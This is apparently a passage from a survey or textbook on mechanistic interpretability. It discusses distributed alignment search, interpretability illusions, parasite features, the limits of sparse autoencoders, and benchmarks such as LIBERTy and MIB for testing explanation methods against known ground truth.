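The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. In this example, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). The natural algorithm stores each input separately, so taking the first input from the source should change the answer to "true". h₁ is −0.34 for the base and 0.60 for the source, and h₂ is 0.94 for the base. Replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network still outputs "false".

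The network does store the inputs separately, but its weights rotate the pair by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mix of both. If we rotate the hidden values back, the first coordinate is exactly x₁ and the second is x₂. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the output becomes "true", as the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. It computes

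new activation = R⁻¹(unswapped part of R·h_base + swapped part of R·h_source)

where R is a rotation and h_base and h_source are the activations from the two runs. The search keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts R by gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, until the outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates.

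Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that compares two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The algorithm they proposed for the network checks each pair and then compares the two results. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while the best alignment with groups of neurons found by exhaustive search reached 0.60. They then tested whether the direction for "the first pair matches" just stored the objects. An attempt to extract the first object from it scored 0.51, no better than chance, so the network had computed whether the pair matched rather than only storing the objects.

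The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again found a perfect alignment (an IIA of 1.00), this time with an algorithm that stores whether one word implies the other. But the direction for this relation could be split into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network was storing both words at that point and could still work out the relation later. The perfect alignment had not been enough to tell whether the network stored the relation itself or the two words.

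DAS can also overfit, because it searches for whatever rotation makes the swaps succeed. Geiger and colleagues report these scores on the same data they used to learn the rotations. When they applied DAS to random networks that could not do the equality task, it failed in small ones, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Large language models have very large layers, so the comparison with random networks matters more for them.

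### A simple algorithm in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. In their version, the search also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They asked Alpaca to say yes if a price fell between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. It was right 85% of the time.

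They compared four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly. The table shows the best IIA for each, along with the approximate score of a random rotation.

| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
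| The pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against each limit. The top two algorithms are compatible, since the one with a single variable leaves the other check to the final step. The IIA would not normally be much higher than 0.85, because Alpaca, unlike the algorithms, sometimes gives the wrong answer.

The best evidence that this was not overfitting comes from tests on new instructions. A rotation learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. With irrelevant text before the question, or with "True" and "False" as the answers instead of "yes" and "no", the IIA was still 0.83. In a randomly initialised model of the same design, the search reached an IIA of 0.69, barely above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and the IIA fell to zero on the new instructions.

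The Alpaca result is still a good demonstration that a simple algorithm can predict what happens inside a fairly large model. But it covers one narrow task, and Wu and colleagues note that even a perfect IIA would not make their abstraction the only correct one. Sutter and colleagues go further and argue that agreement under swaps is necessary but not sufficient, because a learned map can combine directions that the network does not use together.

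Their addition example was harder than the price task. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, but searching with rotations does not find the carry inside it. A slightly more flexible map made the swaps work, though Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a spurious connection. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search does not show that the structure is missing. The model may add in some other way, or it may represent the carry in a form that rotations cannot isolate.

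### Larger models and partial fits

Since 2024, researchers have extracted features from models with billions of parameters using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Barez and colleagues describe this as part of a shift from small demonstrations to large language models, where AI laboratories have also begun to trace circuits with attribution graphs. They leave open whether such methods are good enough to catch the failures that matter most for safety. Tests of exact algorithms still tend to use models with a few billion parameters, and the scores are often well below perfect.

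An intermediate IIA could mean that the algorithm is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell these cases apart. They keep only the inputs that the network gets right and link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the answer the algorithm predicts. They then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to such a group.

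They first tried this on GPT-2 small after training it to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a condition that is true half the time. They started with the deliberately crude hypothesis that one place in the network stores the final answer, and chose a place with an IIA of 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, those where "A and B" was true and those where it was false. Swaps worked within each group but mostly failed between them. The natural explanation is that this place stores only C.

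A short calculation supports this. Suppose the place stores only C and the three conditions are independent. If C is true in the source, which happens half the time, the network and the hypothesis both give "true" after a swap. If C is false, they agree only when "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which has probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8. The expected IIA is 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 = 0.81, close to the 0.78 they found.

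Li, Tan and colleagues then repeated the procedure on "A and B" and separated A from B. They conclude that the network follows the formula as written rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)". The two formulas always give the same answer, so testing only inputs and outputs could not have distinguished them.

Their next test used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model reads ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that it stores the position of the relevant statement and uses this to look up the answer. Only 24% of pairs could be swapped in both directions. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but poorly for the six in between. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had already found this pattern in 2025 by checking each position, and the new method recovered it without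 position being specified in advance. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features could pick out new inputs on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 98%. The positional explanation is therefore reliable for a group of inputs that we can recognise in advance, which is more useful to know than its average accuracy.

This method requires someone to propose a task and an algorithm first, and so far the algorithms have mostly had a single variable. High scores within a group can also mislead. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, Li, Tan and colleagues looked for a part of the network that stores the language people speak in a city, separately from facts such as its country. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention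 with no effect would score just as well. The 98% is therefore weak evidence that the network stores language there. Swaps between languages failed, which is strong evidence that this alignment did not find where language is stored.

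## Why a successful intervention can leave the mechanism undetermined

Even a swap that changes a network's output exactly as an algorithm predicts can fit several incompatible accounts of how the network works.

### Estimands and identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions allow only one value for it. Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt this standard and to begin by naming their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. For example, "Does this layer control refusals?" is too vague, but a researcher could ask how much the refusal rate changes if we overwrite the layer's activations with specified values. Knowing only that the activations predict refusals does not identify this quantity, because something in an earlier layer could affect both.

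Evidence often narrows the possibilities to an equivalence class, which is a set of hypotheses that no available test can tell apart. In the loan example, the two savings equations that differ only in the sign of the personal term form such a class. Both equations give the same figure for the score the refused applicant would have had with an income of 50, so that score is identifiable, but the applicant's personal term is not.

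The size of the class depends on which tests are possible. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

Joshi and colleagues then apply these ideas to common claims. A typical patching experiment shows that changing a set of components is sufficient to shift the output, on average over the prompts tested. Researchers often say they have found "the mechanism", which implies that the components are also necessary and that no others would do. Suppose a network answers correctly if either of two heads works. Restoring one head in a damaged run brings the answer back, but disabling one head in a normal run changes nothing, so each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the network needs both heads, the results are reversed. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse testing both what happens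 when components are restored and what happens when they are disabled.

Whether a component was necessary for a particular answer also depends on what the researcher holds fixed. In GPT-2, the regular name movers look unnecessary if the backup name movers can take over, but much more important if the backup heads are held at their usual values. Halpern's definition of causation holds facts fixed for a similar reason.

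Steering raises a related problem. A researcher steers a model by adding a multiple of some direction v to its activations:

new activation = activation + α × v

If refusals become more common as α rises, the researcher has found a way to control refusals. This doesn't establish that the model has a refusal variable, meaning that v carries a value the network computes and uses. Joshi and colleagues point out that v may mix several concepts, that other directions may work equally well, and that the effect may rely on a shortcut outside the network's natural computation. The claim that v is a refusal variable becomes more credible if the same direction works on different kinds of text and if its effects combine with the rest of the computation as a causal model predicts.

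### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch along a single direction, such as one found by DAS, can work through a route that the network does not normally use. For the patch to change the output, the source and base activations must differ along that direction, and moving along it must affect later layers. A variable that the network really uses meets both conditions. So can a direction that combines a disconnected part, which differs between inputs but has no effect on later layers, with a dormant part, which could affect later layers but normally stays constant.

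Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x and outputs the same number:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The input reaches the output only through h₃. Suppose the base is 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the source is 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5). We patch along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The patch raises the sum of h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 5 without changing their difference, so it adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ gives the same result, although h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always zero in normal operation.

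Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small when it completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but the original study of the circuit found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on this MLP and on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

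The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into 768 before adding them to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of its dimensions therefore cannot affect anything that follows, so the researchers could remove the disconnected part of a direction and patch only the rest. Every dimension of the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part that has no direct effect on the three main name movers. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A figure above 100% means that the log-odds favored the wrong name on average after the patch.

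| Patch | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all activations | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without the part name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

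In the MLP, patching the single direction had a substantial effect, but patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. The MLP could in principle contain two genuine signals that normally cancel out, and the patch might disturb only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible as a general explanation because they expect to find such directions in every MLP between two communicating components. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, which had an even stronger effect. This is strong evidence that the search can create a pathway instead of finding an existing one.

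The same phenomenon may explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME could edit facts in layers where tracing found little sign of them. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention depends almost entirely on the disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

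### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called their finding an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, rejected the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations vary with the input, and that this variation can extend into dimensions that the next layer ignores. A direction that the network uses may therefore have a large disconnected part, and a test that penalises this could reject correct explanations.

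For example, they calculate that even h₃ in the small network fails the test. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction h₃ has a disconnected part. When they remove that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8. But their calculation also weakens the patch, because it uses the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe a patch along the whole line that the remaining part defines, which gives an output of 5.

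The full-strength test also gives 5 for the misleading diagonal between h₁ and h₂. A network with one output responds to its hidden values along only one line, so removing the disconnected part leaves the same line in both cases. The small network is therefore a poor way to judge the test, whichever calculation we use. In GPT-2, the test did distinguish the MLP direction from the residual-stream direction.

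Wu and colleagues also object, more convincingly, that the MLP direction flipped only about 4% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right. They would have concluded from its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) that it was not a real variable. Their own replication gave 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They add that log-odds can exaggerate small effects. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference for that name without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend log-odds by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three patches of this strength could together change the answer.

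Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. With so little data, the search only has to find a direction that makes the model return the source's answer, and this direction would probably not work for other facts.

Both groups agree that information about the order of the names is in the residual stream, not the MLP, so their disagreement is partly about vocabulary. A low IIA was enough to cast doubt on the explanation in this case, but it doesn't show whether an incorrect explanation can also score highly.

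### Several explanations with perfect scores

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. For inputs A and B, XOR can be calculated as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". The two formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. For example, when both inputs are true, "A or B" and "A and B" are both true, while "A and not B" and "B and not A" are both false.

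The researchers first proposed algorithms and searched for their intermediate variables among the neurons. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found both in the network with a perfect IIA of 1, each in several different places. They then worked in the opposite direction, looking for circuits, or parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and asking which logical operations the neurons in each circuit performed. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

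Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as incompatible only if they addressed the same behaviour and simplified the network in the same way, yet named different algorithms or locations. This criterion excludes pairs in which one explanation is just a more detailed version of the other, since both can be right.

These results show that a perfect score does not single out one explanation. They do not establish how many rival explanations fit a typical finding about a large language model, where nobody can check every candidate. They also affect how we should interpret the experiment in which Li, Tan and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 had learned "(A and B) or C" and not an equivalent formula. Evidence for one formula counts against the other only if researchers also search for the other and fail to find it.

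Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network's behaviour can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. The choice of explanation matters more when the network receives new kinds of input, because explanations that agree on every case tested so far may give different predictions for the new ones.

### What happens when the alignment map is unrestricted

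DAS uses only rotations as alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more flexible ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, one can match any network to any algorithm without this restriction.

Suppose, for example, that a network adds two-digit numbers and that each problem produces a different pattern of activations in some layer. The pattern then identifies the problem, even if the network never computes a carry. An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table that computes the carry for each pattern and stores it in a separate coordinate. When a researcher swaps the carry in 27 + 64, the map has to translate the result back into some pattern that makes the later layers output 81 instead of 91. The swap will succeed, but only because the map computes the carry.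 Someone could build a similar map for an algorithm that nobody believes the network uses.

Restricting the map to rotations rules out such codebooks, but it assumes that networks represent variables along straight directions. Growing evidence suggests that they sometimes do not. A rotation can therefore miss a variable that the network represents. A more flexible map may find it, but that success is weaker evidence that the variable is there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information.

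### Parasite features

In their 2026 paper on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues show that even a map slightly more flexible than a rotation can produce false findings. They first imagine a copy of a language model with one extra neuron. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. A map can still link the neuron to a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the recorded gender through this map then changes "is" to "are", although the model never uses the neuron.

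This kind of false link is a parasite feature. It combines two directions that are causally unrelated in the network. The discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, and a push along the steering direction changes the output. Parasite features can occur in real models without an extra neuron, because these models already contain many directions that separate inputs.

Swapping one coordinate of a linear map changes the activation as follows:

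new activation = base + [r · (source − base)] × w

The map reads the difference between the two inputs along the direction r and writes the result along the direction w. A rotation must use the same direction for both, but a more general linear map can read the difference along one direction, amplify it, and write it along another.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists under three assumptions:

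1. Steerability: there is a steering direction with a threshold s. The network gives one output when activations lie above s on this direction and the other output when they lie below −s.
2. Discrimination: there is a discriminative direction with a threshold d. All inputs with the property lie above d, and all inputs without it lie below −d.
3. Sufficient separation: the two directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + s) / 2d.

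In the third assumption, "gap" is the smallest distance between any input's activation and a steering threshold, and "max" is the largest distance of any activation from zero along the steering direction. "Spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

To illustrate the proof with invented numbers, suppose that sentences about men lie between −1.3 and −1.1 on the gender direction and sentences about women between 1.1 and 1.3. Then d can be 1, and the spread is 0.2. On the verb direction, all the sentences lie between −4 and −3, and the model writes a singular verb below −2 and a plural one above 2. The gap is therefore 1, max is 4 and s is 2. The third assumption holds because 1 / 0.2 = 5 is greater than (4 + 2) / 2 = 3.

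The map can now multiply any difference in gender by a number between 3 and 5, such as 4, and add the result along the verb direction. A swap between two sentences about women moves the activation by at most 0.8, so the verb stays the same. Swapping the gender from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moves it by at least 2.2 × 4 = 8.8. Even an activation that starts at −4 therefore reaches at least 4.8, and the verb becomes plural.

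The theorem also requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs, which its assumptions don't state. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so without this agreement the network can't match the algorithm on every swap. A model that is good at addition nearly meets this condition. The condition fails for an algorithm in which gender determines the verb, because the model correctly writes "the woman is". The construction still explains how swaps between genders can control the verb.

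Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions. A rotation cannot amplify the difference between the classes, so that difference must already be large enough to push the activation across the steering threshold.

### From gender to verbs, and from carries to sums

The first experiment used Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Sutter and colleagues took sentences such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and proposed an absurd algorithm that follows "man" with "is" and "woman" with "are". Their map applied a rotation and then a linear transformation to just two of the resulting coordinates. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new ones.

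Swapping the subject's gender strongly affected whether Pythia-1B preferred singular or plural verbs, and the swaps worked better with this map than with a rotation alone. In a plot of the two coordinates for layer 4, the sentences separated by gender along one diagonal, while the verb changed along the other. In the same plot for real agreement between a verb and a singular or plural subject, the two directions could coincide, and each sentence already lay in the region for its correct verb.

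The flexible map also worked better than a rotation in Qwen2-1.5B, but the two were about equally effective in GPT-2 medium. Rotations may therefore find parasite features too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers made a review's topic control its sentiment label. Swapping the topic between food and entertainment made the intended label, "positive" or "negative", 37 times more likely relative to the other on average, even though the review's adjectives stayed the same.

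Nobody is likely to believe that gender controls verb number, so the parasite feature for gender does little harm. The carry in two-digit addition is more serious, because an interpretability benchmark had proposed it as a plausible variable. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the carry worked with the flexible map, most successfully in layer 20. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions the map had found. The model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. When they removed two random dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%.

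If the digits are random, 45% of additions require a carry, so removing the network's only record of the carry should have lowered accuracy far more. Sutter and colleagues caution that networks can compensate for removed parts, as GPT-2 does with its backup name movers. They therefore regard the small drop in accuracy as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use these dimensions.

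Another of their tests is more convincing because compensation cannot explain it. They trained new maps, each meant to make a swap of the carry change the answer by a different number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B is very unlikely to have a variable that adds 7 to a sum whenever the ones digits come to more than 9. Since the method appears to find one anyway, its success with the ordinary carry is weak evidence that the model has a carry variable. The model may still represent the carry in some non-linear form.

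Makelov and colleagues found a special case of a parasite feature, one in which later layers completely ignore the discriminative direction. In general, parasite features can use information that the network needs for other tasks. They can also produce activations that are normal for the network but not for the given inputs, so researchers cannot rely on unusual activations to detect them.

The definition's weak point is the phrase "causally unrelated", which Sutter and colleagues do not define formally. They suggest two signs that directions are unrelated: the directions concern separate features of the data, or moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the boundary between outputs on the steering direction. The first sign is easy to recognise for gender and verb number, but it is much less helpful for a carry and a tens digit, which are related in any correct method of addition.

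### Ruling out rival explanations

Researchers can limit alignment maps to rotations, or to whatever form they have independent reason to expect. Even rotations can mislead, so researchers also need tests that a false explanation would fail. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components include every causal route, the patch does not activate dormant routes, and the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest. A high score does not show that these assumptions hold, which they summarise as "validation is not identification".

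The experiments above suggest three checks: patching the whole component as well as the single direction, removing the supposed variable, and training the same map on an absurd algorithm. The last is especially useful because it measures how easily the method produces a false positive. A high score for the carry means little unless absurd alternatives, such as adding 7, score much lower.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without choosing which algorithm it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then compare internal representations. If the networks share an algorithm, a variant of the first should resemble the second network about as closely as it resembles the first.

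One test of the method used six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two count the numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. For language models choosing between two names, the average similarity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The method could let researchers study a small model and apply the result to a larger one. However, it does not identify which algorithm the models share, and for trained models it requires a known circuit.

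### Why sparse autoencoders do not give a unique set of features

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid the need to propose an algorithm, since they learn features directly from activations. They are trained on this objective:

minimise: reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

The first term rewards features from which the autoencoder can rebuild the original activations. On its own, it barely constrains the features, because we can blend them in any reversible way and undo the blending before rebuilding the activations without changing the error. The second term favours explanations with few active features, which rules out many of these blends, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several different sets of features can still do about equally well.

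The number of available features can also change which concepts an autoencoder finds. Suppose that a network represents "red" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and represents a red square as their sum. An autoencoder with two features can represent a red square as "red" plus "square", with a total strength of 2. One with a third feature can add "red square", which points along the diagonal and needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Both autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly, but if training penalizes total strength, it favors a separate "red square" feature in the larger one.

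Similar differences also appear in experiments. Lin and Liu report that Leask and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and features from larger autoencoders could be broken down into combinations of features from smaller ones. This is evidence against a single natural list of features that every sparse autoencoder finds.

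Naming the features does not solve the problem. Researchers often ask a language model to describe a feature and then check whether the description predicts when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that such descriptions can score highly even for random structure. A good score shows that the description matches the feature's activity, but not that the network uses the feature or that another autoencoder would find it.

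### Learning from varied data

Causal representation learning studies when data are enough to recover the underlying variables that produced them. Its methods usually assume that an unknown process turns these variables into observations, such as a sentiment and a topic into a text. Researchers look for conditions under which only one set of variables fits the data, apart from harmless differences in order and scale. These conditions typically include having data from several situations in which different variables have changed.

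Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply this approach to language models. They learn from pairs of samples that differ in one or more concepts, without labels for which concepts changed or how many. If the changes are varied enough, the learned features provably match the concepts that changed, up to order and scale. Ordinary sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee, because low reconstruction error and few active features do not show that the data varied in the necessary way.

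The guarantee depends on what changes in the data. Suppose every pair that turns a positive review into a negative one also changes the topic from films to restaurants. No method could determine from these pairs alone whether a feature represents sentiment or topic. Adding negative film reviews and positive restaurant reviews would help, but adding more pairs of the same kind would not. Researchers can therefore use the theory to decide what data to collect, although checking that real text varies enough for every concept of interest can be hard.

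How much researchers need to identify depends on what they want to do. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a simple yes-or-no classifier can work with linear mixtures of the true features, because a straight boundary can still separate the two classes after mixing. Steering may require only the right group of dimensions for a concept, even if the individual features within the group remain mixed. Editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires identifying the individual features, which is the strongest form of identification.

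## Tests against explanations known to be correct

A link between a subject's gender and the number of a verb was easy to recognise as false, because everyone involved knew English grammar. Most explanations of a trained network can't be checked this way. If a method indicates that a model relied on an applicant's education, nobody has a record of what the model actually used to compare it with. Asking people to judge doesn't help much, since an explanation can be convincing without being accurate. Researchers have therefore written texts whose concepts they control, set shared tasks on real networks, and simulated systems that science already describes well.

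### Texts with controlled concepts

The causal concept effect measures how much a model's output changes when someone changes a concept, such as gender or work experience, in the process that produces a text. For a whole population of texts, it is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where f(X) is the model's output for text X, and the concept C changes from c to c′. For a single text x, it is

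ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)

Here x′ is the counterfactual text that the same process would have produced with the new value and all random factors unchanged. If a model gives a CV a 30% chance of being "outstanding" and its counterfactual a 45% chance, the effect on that label is 15 percentage points. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing x′.

x′ is hard to obtain. To build CEBaB, a 2022 dataset, Abraham and colleagues asked people to rewrite short restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts. Many popular explanation methods did no better on it than a simple method that compared reviews with different values of the concept. However, each rewritten review is only a guess at what the original reviewer would have written.

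Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid the guess by writing the structural causal model themselves. They built three datasets, each with at least eight concepts. In the first, a model predicts violence at work from interviews with nurses. In the second, it predicts a disease from medical forum posts, and in the third, it rates job applicants from personal statements. A program draws the concept values from equations with random noise. GPT-4o then turns them into a text of 300 to 350 words, using a persona (a few facts about the author) and a template for the structure. GPT-4o runs without randomness, so the same instructions always give the same text.

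In the nurse dataset, the equation for a nurse's department is

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, race is 0 for African Americans, and departments 1 and 2 are intensive care and psychiatry. Suppose the noise for an African American man is 0.7. The sum is 1.6, so he works in psychiatry. If he had been a woman, the same noise would have given 1.1, which means intensive care. GPT-4o therefore writes the counterfactual interview with a new gender and a new department, but with the same persona and template. This follows Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction, and abduction is trivial because the program recorded the noise.

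Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. They trained three small models on the simulated data and used Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without such training. The table shows the results for the seven methods that can explain single cases. The last column is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identified which of two concept changes would raise an output more. Guessing would score about 0.5.

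| How the method estimates the effect | Error (0 is best) | Order correct (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Compares with texts that a model trained on the task represents similarly | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Compares with texts whose predicted concepts have similar probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Compares with texts that share the other predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Compares with texts that a general sentence model represents similarly | 0.49 | 0.65 |
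| Compares with texts that an untuned language model represents similarly | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Asks a language model to rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erases the concept from the activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method had an advantage in some of these tests. It finds similar texts using a DeBERTa language model trained on the task, and one of the five models it had to explain was also a DeBERTa trained on that task. Its error was 0.16 for that model but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where the runner-up's error was 0.52. Its lead is therefore small when the model it explains is very different from the one it uses to find similar texts.

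Rewriting by a language model had been the best method on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think it did well there because people and language models edit short texts in much the same way, so the test rewarded imitation of human editors. Its poor score on the new data also has a cause that reflects less badly on it. The correct effect of gender includes the change of department, which follows from an equation that the rewriting model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was not given. Someone studying how a predictor reacts to the word "male" in an interview would want to change that word and leave the department alone. The datasets instead measure the effect of gender in a simulated world where it also influences a nurse's career. Methods that compare existing texts from that world can pick up such influences.

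The choice of instructions also put rewriting at a slight disadvantage. Toker and colleagues write that rewriting worked best when they told Gemini to hold the causes of the changed concept constant and let its effects vary. But in their comparison on the job data, rewriting got the order right 54% of the time with those instructions and 58% when they told Gemini to hold all other concepts constant. Even 58% is well below the best matching method's score.

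No method reliably identified the concepts that mattered most overall. The concepts that mattered most in GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants were work experience, education and race. The best method listed age instead of race, which would be a serious mistake in an audit for discrimination.

Because the true effects are available, the datasets also show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. GPT-4o's ratings of applicants changed by 0.36 when age changed, summed over the possible labels, whereas the simulated world implied a change of 0.91. Toker and colleagues suggest that developers have trained such models to pay less attention to demographic traits. This may be right, but GPT-4o was not trained on these data and also reacted weakly to medical symptoms. In the nurse interviews, it reacted to race more strongly than any other model, and more strongly than the simulated world implied.

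### Shared tasks on real networks

Controlled texts give correct answers about a model's outputs, but not about its internal workings. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods for examining a network's internals. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks include completing a sentence with the right name, two-digit arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions about colours and school science. Researchers submit their results for scoring on test data they cannot see.

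One track of the benchmark is about finding circuits. A method ranks the connections in a network by importance. The benchmark keeps a small share of the top connections, then larger and larger shares, and each time gives the remaining connections the values they would have for an altered prompt. It then calculates

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

where m is the strength of the preference for the right answer over the answer to the altered prompt, and "empty" means that no connection keeps its normal value. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 for the empty one. A circuit with m = 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75. A circuit with m = 5 has a faithfulness of 1.25, perhaps because it leaves out heads that normally hold the right answer back.

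Someone looking for the parts that help a model do a task would prefer the second circuit, but both circuits are off by 0.25 as descriptions of the model. The benchmark therefore has two scores. The circuit performance ratio averages faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and the circuit-model distance averages |1 − faithfulness| over the same sizes.

The best methods on both scores were versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection instead of running every patch. The most accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps, as integrated gradients does. Its distance was 0.03 for GPT-2 on the name task, where random rankings scored 0.75, and 0.22 for Llama on the harder science questions.

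A circuit with a low distance behaves like the model, but it may not be the circuit the model uses. Mueller and colleagues could check this in only one network, which they had trained to do the name task with a circuit they chose. For that network, they report how often a method ranks a true connection above a false one (chance is 0.5).

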